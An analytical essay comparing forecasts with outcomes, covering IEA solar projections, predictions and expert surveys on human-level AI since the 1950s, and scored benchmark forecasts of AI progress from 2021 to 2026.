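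The 2025 edition forecasts average additions of between 540 and 650 GW a year to 2035, depending on the scenario, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. The IEA's count for 2025 was 605 GW, as reported in pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). That is near the middle of the forecast range, but it doesn't test the forecast, because the edition came out in November 2025, when the year was nearly over. The edition also repeats the earlier pattern of forecasting annual additions over the next decade that are about equal to the current year's.

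The cost assumptions, at least, look better. PV Tech's *Economic and demographic trends to create opportunities for solar* (2025) reports that the IEA assumed a further 40% fall in cost between 2024 and 2035. With additions of 540–650 GW a year, capacity would roughly quadruple, and a decline of 20–25% per doubling would reduce costs by about 34–45%, a range that includes the IEA's figure. The flat forecast now rests mainly on the difficulty of fitting so much solar into electricity grids, which pv magazine gives as the reason for the lower of the two scenarios.

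Successive IEA forecasts have begun to settle. Evans (2026), in *‘Largest energy shock in history’ is ‘turbocharging’ electrification*, reports that the main scenarios changed little in the 2026 edition, despite the energy crisis over the Strait of Hormuz. The medium-term solar forecast was 3.6 terawatts both for 2025–30, in pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025), and for 2026–31, in Touriño Jacobo (2026), *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*. The agency had lowered the 2025 forecast, after a decade of upward revisions, because of policy changes in the United States and China.

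Growth may be levelling off this time. TaiyangNews' *Global Solar PV Installs Hit 664 GW In 2025; 8% Drop Ahead* reports that SolarPower Europe expects installations to fall by 8% in 2026, mainly because China changed its market rules. That would be the first decline in more than two decades. China's new five-year plan implies about 220 GW of new solar capacity a year, measured at the grid connection, compared with 315 GW in 2025. But Jäger-Waldau notes that China met its previous 2030 target in 2024, and some market forecasts for 2026 still show growth.

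If solar does level off, the IEA's latest editions will look accurate, but so would any forecaster who had predicted a plateau every year. The latest editions will also be harder to compare with earlier ones, because the 2025 *Outlook* no longer gives scenario figures for renewables in 2030. The yearly totals should still settle the main disagreement by then, since Lopez, Keiner and Breyer expect the world to be adding 1,000 GW a year by 2030 at the latest, while the IEA's forecast averages about 600.

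## Predictions of human-level AI from the 1950s to 2026

People who predict human-level AI can't check their forecasts each year, as solar forecasters can against worldwide installations, because no one can measure how much of it has arrived so far.

Early predictions were often far too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Recent predictions come from larger groups and better surveys, but almost none of the predicted dates have passed, so it is hard to tell whether they are more reliable.

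### The 95 predictions

The best-known study of older AI predictions is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), which analysed a database of 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The predictions most often placed its arrival 15 to 25 years after they were made. The study found that experts contradicted each other considerably, and their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had already failed.

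Many of the original statements were imprecise. In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong explains that he had to interpret phrases such as "within thirty years" and "during this century", which could mean a range or an end date. He used only dates that someone had predicted, or the midpoint of a range. The database includes his own 2007 prediction that AI would arrive in 2207, which he no longer stands by.

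The clustering of predictions at 15 to 25 years ahead is suspicious because forecasters who were learning about a fixed date should give shorter lead times as it approaches. Someone who predicted in 1970 that human-level AI would arrive in 1990, and in 2010 that it would arrive in 2030, would have put it 20 years away both times, despite four decades of new evidence.

The comparison with failed predictions is harder to interpret, because failed predictions tend to have short lead times even if forecasters never change their habits. Suppose every forecaster since 1960 had chosen a date either 15 or 60 years ahead. By 2012, all the 15-year predictions made before 1997 would have failed, but none of the 60-year predictions would have come due. If a prediction made in 2012 looks like one made in 1970, it won't necessarily fail too, but the dates give no evidence that forecasters have learned.

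### The misread column

The finding about experts was a mistake. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, points out in the post *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* that the database never divided people into experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how each person reached a prediction. One label in that column, "expert authority", covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. It applied to 62 of the 95 predictions, the same number the paper attributed to experts.

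Several people, including Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks, were in both groups because they had given reasons on one occasion but not on another. Armstrong and Sotala agree that the finding depends on this error.

Armstrong then compared four groups that better reflect expertise. Here "AGI researchers" are people working specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do.

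| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, although Armstrong calls the data "incredibly sparse". People who expect AGI soon are probably more likely to work on it, so the AGI researchers' optimism may have come before their expertise. The difference therefore doesn't make them more accurate. The preference for dates 10 to 25 years ahead remained after the correction in every group except the last.

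### How much the early failures prove

There is little evidence that AI researchers have always predicted human-level AI too early, a claim often used to argue that people should discount what researchers say now. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a reanalysis of an edited version of an existing dataset, contains only six predictions from before 1980. Those six tended to have shorter lead times than later ones.

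The reanalysis also found that people who made public statements predicted earlier dates than similar people who answered surveys. Someone who expects AI in 15 years has more reason to write an article about it than someone who expects it in 150 years. A survey in the 1970s by the computer scientist Donald Michie covered about ten times as many people as the known public predictions of that era, and it suggests that most computer scientists correctly thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. Armstrong and Sotala's database counted the whole survey as a single prediction.

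The famous failed predictions therefore reflect who spoke up more than what the field believed. This is a good reason to prefer a survey of any date to a collection of quotations, but it doesn't show that the newest surveys are accurate. To be right, Michie's respondents only had to say "not for a long time", which is much easier than predicting the correct decade.

### The surveys of AI researchers

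Around 2013 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked several groups of experts when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive. The median respondent gave it an even chance by about 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075 (Müller and Bostrom 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*).

Larger surveys followed. Katja Grace led four of them, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on their methods. She and her colleagues wrote to researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and asked mostly the same questions each time. In the first three surveys, they asked some participants when machines without human help would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation.

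| Survey | Participants | Even chance: every task | Even chance: every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | more than a century away |
| 2022 | about 700 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

An early summary, *2022 AI expert survey results*, gave 2059 for the 2022 survey. The fourth survey, from December 2024, had more than 1,000 participants. AI Impacts published it in September 2026.

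The dates in the table differ slightly from ordinary medians. Each participant linked three years to three probabilities. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average reached 50%. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) bases its date for machines being able to do every task on 1,714 sets of answers.

Summarising a survey with a single year can hide disagreement among participants. Suppose one participant is certain that AI will arrive in 2030 and another that it will arrive in 2100. The average of their probability curves is 50% between those years, so any year in that period would summarise it equally well. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) prefers to report a range, and shows that fitting and averaging the curves both involve judgement. His processing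 of the survey data gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

Critics also worry that the survey respondents may not represent the field. In a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), one reader noted that the response rate in 2023 was only 15%, and suspected that researchers who were unconcerned about AI risk had ignored the invitation. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues took steps to reduce such bias and tested for it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They could compare participants with non-participants on known characteristics, but they could not know what the non-participants would have predicted.

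### Tasks and occupations

The wording of the question changed the answer far more than a year of progress did. In 2023, participants expected every occupation to be automated 69 years later than every task. In 2022, the gap was 104 years.

The second milestone can't come after the first, because an occupation consists of tasks. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but at least one set of dates must be badly wrong.

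The survey told both groups to think about feasibility, not adoption. This counts against the explanation in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, which suggests that the occupations question gets later dates because it requires economic deployment as well as ability. A likelier reason is that the occupations version first made people think about particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated, and it is harder to imagine a machine doing a surgeon's work than to agree that machines will do "every task".

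The way participants stated their uncertainty had a smaller effect. Some gave the year by which human-level AI would have a given probability of arriving, and others gave the probability that it would arrive by a given year. The second format usually produced later dates.

Rewording the question shifted researchers' estimates by several decades for when human-level AI would arrive, so many of them probably had no settled view and worked one out while filling in the form.

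### Why a steady median proves little

Between 2016 and 2022, the median forecast for when AI could do every task moved by only a year or two, even though language models improved enormously. It then moved 13 years closer in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. If one year's news could move the median that far, researchers probably knew little about the date even when their forecasts were stable. The 2023 survey also drew on six conferences and journals rather than two, which may account for some of the change.

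In the surveys, researchers' expected wait until AI can do every task fell from 45 years in 2016 to about 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. The wait shrank faster than time passed, whereas older forecasts kept predicting the same number of years. The drop is consistent with researchers learning, but they could also have been overreacting to a striking product.

Repeated surveys give similar results partly because they sample the same population. If researchers' predicted dates for human-level AI had a standard deviation of 40 years, the average of 700 independent answers would typically be within about 1.5 years of the average for all researchers, and the average of 1,714 answers within about 1 year. A larger survey therefore measures researchers' opinions more accurately, but it doesn't reduce any bias they share.

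Medians that move together have the same weakness. From 2022 to 2023, the dates for tasks and for occupations both became much earlier, probably because respondents to both questions had seen the same new chatbots. The 2023 median also fell within the 2040–2050 range that Müller and Bostrom had reported a decade earlier. The medians in both intervening surveys were outside that range, so the 2023 result should not be counted as confirmation.

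Individual researchers' forecasts varied widely around these medians. AI Impacts reported that participants in the 2023 survey "disagreed a lot". The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to question the same people repeatedly. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attributed roughly half of the total variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to the uncertainty each expert reported. By comparison, disagreement accounts for about a tenth of the uncertainty in inflation forecasts when inflation is on target.

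The LEAP figure covers all of the panel's questions, not just long-range ones. Still, it suggests that a single AI expert's forecast reflects about half of the uncertainty, and that the panel's median omits the other half, which comes from disagreement among experts.

### A forecast for 2054 that came due in 2026

The December 2024 survey also asked when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of these seven problems. The median answer was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

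On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, dates from 1859 and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step.

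The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent programs had checked the proof. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that his own check at the University of Waterloo found no errors in any of the 175,187 files.

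OpenAI had already announced a solution to another of the seven problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, in September. *A Swarm of 10,000 AI Agents Solved Navier-Stokes* (Linford, 2026) reports that the solution came from about 10,000 AI agents and also had a Lean-checked proof. The researchers' median was therefore about 28 years too late, even if Alpöge's work with Claude doesn't count as AI solving a problem alone.

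A median is only the point at which the chances are even, so an early outcome doesn't automatically discredit it. Suppose the researchers had thought the chance of a solution was the same every year. With a median 30 years away, the chance of a solution within two years would be

$$1 - 0.5^{2/30} \approx 4.5\%$$

Events with a 4.5% chance do happen. Checking a forecast of 2054 at the end of 2026 is also a one-sided test, because by then the forecast could have proved far too late but not yet right or too early. Anyone who looks only at long-range forecasts that can already be judged will therefore find only those that were too late.

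Other forecasters did little better. In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. That is more optimistic than the 2024 survey, but the condition is easier to meet. If the chance is again assumed to be constant from year to year, the forecast implies only about a 6% chance in the first year. Todd had given a 7% chance by December 2027. He names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who foresaw it.

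The warning signs did not become obvious just before the event either. In August 2026, The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* described the remaining Millennium problems as equally out of reach for AI and humans, but one of them was solved within weeks.

Simon and Newell expected AI to prove an important new theorem far too soon, while the researchers of 2024 expected it to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the hardest problems in mathematics, 28 years too late. Adding a few decades to every AI forecast to correct for the errors of the 1950s would have made the 2024 forecast worse. But mathematics may be a special case, because a computer can check a proof and AI systems can practise against the checker. The same researchers' forecasts for nursing or plumbing are therefore not necessarily 28 years too late.

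### From 2027 to 2050 and beyond

By 2026 experts had not converged on a date for human-level AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published in April, found that prediction markets and models based on computing power mostly pointed to the 2030s. LEAP's eighth round of questions, whose results came out in June, gave later median dates of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, according to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on whether anyone can score AGI forecasts.

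At the other end, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that everyone in their group, the AI Futures Project, thought a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report*, published in October, gave 2027 as the year for AGI.

These forecasters are not all predicting the same thing.

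| Forecaster | Date | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | 2050 | AI outperforms top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | 2027 | An AI company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI |
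| *State of AI Report*, October 2026 | 2027 | "AGI", with no definition |

Some of the gap between 2027 and 2050 therefore comes from different definitions. AI could take over AI research years before it outperforms top lawyers, accountants and managers at most of their work, and in that case the AI Futures Project and LEAP could both be right.

The LEAP median of 2050 is also conditional. It applies only if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI has arrived, which the experts gave an 80% chance. Combining the two figures gives a chance of roughly 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% by 2050, so the experts' unconditional median is later than 2050.

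Timing also explains some of the gap. The LEAP experts answered between April 20 and May 11, before AI had solved either of the two Millennium problems, while Lifland and colleagues were reacting to an estimate of Anthropic's research pace that was only weeks old.

The forecasters also disagree about how AI will develop. According to the title of the November update, an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, looks likely in 2027. Forecasters who expect that will also expect AI to meet LEAP's definition soon afterwards, which most of the panel evidently didn't expect.

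Lee complains that nobody will be able to score the last prediction in the *State of AI Report*, "AGI 2027". The report grades its own predictions every year, and counted two hits, five partial hits and three misses among its ten for the past year. One of the misses was a forecast that AI agents would account for 5% of online sales at large retailers, which could be scored because it included a number. At the end of next year, some people will say that AGI has arrived and others that it hasn't, and the report gives no criterion for deciding who is right.

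## Scored forecasts of AI progress, 2021 to 2026

Forecasts of AI's scores on benchmarks, which are sets of test problems with known answers, can be checked by looking up the scores, unlike forecasts of how close AI is to human-level ability. Several groups have forecast such scores since 2021, mostly about a year ahead. Enough of their target dates have passed to compare older forecasts with newer ones.

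### The first contest and its sequel

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accuracy. The forecasters predicted the best score any AI would achieve on several benchmarks by June 30, 2022. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) compares their predictions with the results. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the record when they made their forecasts was 6.9% and they expected 12.7%, but an AI scored 50.3%. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, they expected 57.1% and the outcome was about 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. However, AI improved less than they expected at classifying images altered to mislead it.

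The MATH error looked worse because of bad luck, since the 50.3% result came out on the day the forecasts came due. A day earlier the record was about 7%, and a forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. But timing doesn't explain the whole error. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, to predict the MATH score for 2026, and the group gave only about a 25% chance that it would be above 50.3% even by then.

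The forecasts Steinhardt published in July 2022 for June 2023 were good. His *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the MATH record reached 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and that the MMLU result was at the 66th. Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better. Steinhardt's predictions about where the gains would come from were also mostly right, though he forgot that developers would train larger models on more data. The Hypermind forecasters had a month more information than he did, but their MMLU forecasts were far too low for the second year running.

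### Two to three years ahead

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022, with superforecasters and subject experts taking part. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Four of these were about AI benchmarks. For those four, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

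| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score achieved on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Some of the superforecasters were probably working from old information. Their first-round forecasts, mostly from around July 2022, gave about a 5% chance that the 2024 score on MATH would exceed 55%, although an AI had just reached 50.3%.

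Across all 38 questions, individual participants did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median did not beat the rule either. The rule had an advantage because many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly.

### The survey for 2025

Starting in December 2024, AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter on AI, asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed the 421 responses. The respondents expected unusually fast progress, and half of them thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

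| Quantity | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking challenges | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

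The median benchmark forecasts were mostly close, but the one for Cybench was 20 points too low. Epoch AI suggests two reasons, based on the few dozen explanations that respondents gave. Some respondents didn't extend the existing trend, and others expected companies not to report high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny.

The median FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, partly because two errors offset each other. About a week after the survey opened, OpenAI announced o3, which it said scored about 24%. The median of the forecasts made before that announcement was around 30% below the eventual score, and the median of those made afterwards was around 10% above it. A group of 15 forecasters in Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) overshot by much more. Their median was 65.7%, and even the bottom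 of their middle range, 52%, was too high.

Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. On the benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, which is fairly good calibration, but for revenue only 58% did. Respondents gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk, a 65% chance for autonomy, and a 30% chance for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons, and OpenAI raised all three ratings.

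### The LEAP panel

LEAP's experts are less bullish. Murphy and colleagues report that in the summer of 2025, when the best FrontierMath score was 19%, the experts' median forecast was 31% for the end of 2025, 55% for 2027 and 75% for 2030. The median expert's middle range for 2025, from 23% to 41%, just contained the outcome. Todd reports in his October review of AI forecasts that the score had reached 94% by September 2026. AI had therefore passed the panel's 2030 forecast more than four years early.

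Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, gives his FrontierMath forecast as 32% for the end of 2026 and says he was more bullish than most. But the panel was asked about 2025, 2027 and 2030, not 2026. Since the median forecast for 2025 was 31%, his 32% was probably for 2025. His forecast was about 9 points too low if it was for 2025, and more than 60 points too low if it was for 2026.

The panel made its next benchmark forecast between November 20 and December 20, 2025, about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected a score of 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, and Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%. However, a reader of the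 institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems and that the leading models had each solved one. On a set that size, 14% is about two problems, 33% is five and 53% is eight, so the panel's forecast was too low by only a handful of problems.

The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon were also too low. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, estimates how long a human expert would take to do the software tasks that an AI completes at a given success rate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel forecast the longest time horizon that any AI would reach at 80% success by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

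Todd says that AI had already reached three hours in April. The Forecasting Research Institute dates METR's measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes to May 8, three days before the survey closed. The measurement was slightly below the experts' median, but nearly eight months of the year remained. Todd had forecast 6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9, and thought in October that this forecast was on track.

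In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the panel's median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027. Some gave low figures because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award. Those forecasters were partly predicting how quickly a committee would act, so OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026 counts less against them.

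### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third in the survey for 2025, scored her own forecasts for that year on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She found that they had been somewhat too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. Her revenue forecast of $17 billion was far too low, as the actual figure was about $30.5 billion.

On January 14, 2026, she published forecasts for the end of that year. The longest time horizon at 50% success was then just under five hours. Her median forecast was 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. She also expected a score of around 80% on FrontierMath and annualized revenue of $110 billion (range $60–300 billion) for the same three companies.

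By early March, Cotra thought her time-horizon forecast was already much too low, as she explained on Planned Obsolescence (2026). In February, METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, only two and a half months after its predecessor came out. The estimate's 95% range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's tests had few tasks hard enough to challenge the model. Cotra's new guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours. She worked at METR by then, and she doubted that her colleagues could create tasks long enough to measure the true figure. Her original forecast may therefore never get a precise score.

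She had also named ten tasks. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing five of them by the end of 2026 and about a 20% chance of managing each of the other five. She reviewed these forecasts on August 13 in another post on Planned Obsolescence (2026).

| Area | 80% task | By August | 20% task | By August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player of Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
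| Logistics | Organise a child's party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent 4-minute film | Close | Make a festival-quality short film | Not done |
| Game design | Make a passable visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent 10-hour text game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest IMO problem | Done | Write a paper for a top journal | Arguably done |

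Cotra judged that AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. But the number of successes is compatible with her forecasts being about right, although AI was clearly ahead of them in mathematics. Her probabilities implied about four successes among the easier tasks and one among the harder ones by December. By mid-August, AI had succeeded at two or three of the easier tasks and perhaps one of the harder ones.

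### Did newer forecasts do better?

The table compares forecasts made about a year ahead and measures their skill against a forecast of no change. It includes only the best and worst of the five benchmarks from the survey for 2025, both measured from the scores before o3.

| Forecasters | Benchmark | Months ahead | Score then | Forecast | Outcome | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, 2021 | MATH | 9–11 | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% | 13% |
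| AI Digest survey, from December 2024 | FrontierMath | about 12 | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
| AI Digest survey, from December 2024 | Cybench | about 12 | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| LEAP experts, late 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | about 12 | 7% | 14% | at least 33% | below 30% |
| Cotra, January 2026 | FrontierMath | 11–12 | 41% | about 80% | at least 94% | at most 74% |

All the later forecasts had more skill than Hypermind's forecast of MATH, unless the LiveCodeBench score has since risen far above 53%. But skill didn't rise steadily. LEAP's experts did worse in late 2025 than AI Digest's respondents had a year earlier, and Steinhardt's good forecasts date from 2022. The forecaster and the benchmark seem to have mattered at least as much as the date of the forecast.

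This comparison still overstates the survey's skill for 2025, because many people answered after OpenAI announced o3. A forecast of no change from o3's 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified missed by 9 points and the median respondent missed by 7, so the survey's skill was only 23%.

The benchmarks also differ in difficulty, and some changed while people were forecasting scores on them. OSWorld's maintainers revised most of its tasks in July 2025. On FrontierMath, o3 scored about 19% in Epoch AI's test, while OpenAI had reported 24%.

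There are fewer independent outcomes than scored forecasts. If overall AI progress speeds up, results on mathematics, coding and hacking tests improve together, and everyone who expected a slower year is wrong about all of them. The misses of 2025 and 2026 are therefore closer to one or two independent errors than to a dozen.

Benchmark ceilings will make future forecasts look better whether or not forecasters improve. With FrontierMath at 94%, a forecast of any score between 90% and 100% for next year is unlikely to miss by more than a few points. Judging forecasts for the end of 2026 before the year is over is another one-sided test.

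### Why most of the errors were on the low side

AI progress sped up in 2024, and forecasters had to decide whether the faster trend would last. Todd says his early forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was reasonable when nobody knew which trend would continue, but the faster one did.

The panel's time-horizon forecast fits this explanation well. From 2019 through 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months. If that older trend continued, 1.5 hours in April would become about 3.4 hours by the end of December, which matches the median expert's prediction, though the panellists may have reasoned in some other way. Doubling every four months would give about 6.4 hours, close to Todd's 6.

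A second mistake, which Todd also admits to, is reading percentage scores as if progress were linear. A rise from 2% to 4% looks tiny, but it doubles the number of problems solved, just as a rise from 10% to 20% does. A common way to model this is to assume that the odds of solving a problem, $p/(1-p)$, grow by a constant factor. If a score starts at 2% and the odds double every two months, it goes like this:

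| Months | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2% | 4% | 8% | 14% | 25% | 40% | 57% |

A straight line through the first two scores would give a forecast of about 14% after a year, which is too low. Near the top of the scale, a straight line through a period of rapid gains overshoots instead, because doubling the odds raises a score of 80% only to 89%.

This mistake matters most when scores are very low, as they were on MATH in 2021 and LiveCodeBench Pro in 2025. It explains little of the later miss on FrontierMath, where the score rose from 19% in April 2025 to 40.7% at the end of the year. Extending that rise in a straight line gives about 64% by the end of September 2026, and extending the growth in the odds gives about 68%. The actual score was 94%, so a forecaster who used the right scale but assumed a steady pace would still have predicted far too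 low a score.

Some forecasters also started from outdated numbers. The survey for 2025 gave the three companies' combined revenue as $4.7 billion, but it had already reached around $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow by a factor of 3.4. Applying that growth to the correct figure gives about $22 billion, which removes roughly 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue actually grew by a factor of 4.8.

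### Why taking the median didn't help

Taking the median couldn't remove the expectation of slower progress, because most forecasters shared it. Three quarters of LEAP's experts gave a median forecast of 70% or less for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2027, but AI had passed 90% more than a year before then. In the survey for 2025, the errors happened to offset each other, because forecasts made before o3 erred in the opposite direction from those made after it.

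Comparing different kinds of experts would not have revealed the errors either, because their forecasts were mostly similar. Murphy and colleagues found that differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers were small and rarely statistically significant. Superforecasters also largely agreed with the experts. These groups had all seen the same past scores and faced the same doubt about the trend, so their agreement was not independent confirmation. Many solar forecasters had likewise agreed that growth was about to level off.

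Todd says he had corrected both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved afterwards. The panel apparently had not made the same corrections, since its median forecast from the following spring still matched the old trend.

### Forecasts that held up, and some that came too early

Forecasters did not underestimate everything to do with AI. Most expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd says there hasn't been one. They deserve only modest credit for this, because someone who assumed no change would have scored just as well. AI Digest's respondents overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advances as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

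The XPT's participants were far too optimistic about climate technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. General skepticism about new technology therefore can't explain their low AI forecasts.

Forecasters can underestimate how much people use AI while overestimating how fast its use is growing. Most LEAP panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of working hours by the end of 2025, and Todd puts the outcome at 5.7%. But the survey gave the 2024 share as 2%, which researchers later revised to about 4.1%. The panellists had therefore predicted a doubling, whereas the actual increase was about 40%.

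Company leaders have mostly erred by predicting progress too soon. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, marks three of their predictions for 2025 as missed. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90% of code, Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce, and Elon Musk expected AI to become smarter than any human. The site deliberately collects the most attention-grabbing predictions, and "join the workforce" is vague enough to argue about, so its hit rate is weak evidence about company leaders in general. Todd thinks they were only slightly too optimistic. He estimates that what they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months.

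In his review, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and experts underestimated it somewhat less. He counts the AI 2027 scenario, which describes very rapid progress, among the most accurate forecasts. His own revenue forecast, a median of $225 billion for the end of 2026, may turn out too high.

### From benchmarks to dates

So far, accuracy on benchmarks doesn't seem to show whose forecasts of human-level AI to trust. Among AI Digest's respondents, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The later group did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance. In the XPT, forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, including the risk from AI.

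Forecasters who agree about next year's benchmark scores can still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, an author of AI 2027, whose median date for AGI was around 2031 at the time, and Ege Erdil, who has argued publicly that AGI is several decades away. They disagree largely about how much one can infer from benchmarks. The tasks in RE-Bench, for instance, are tidy and give quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many projects at once.

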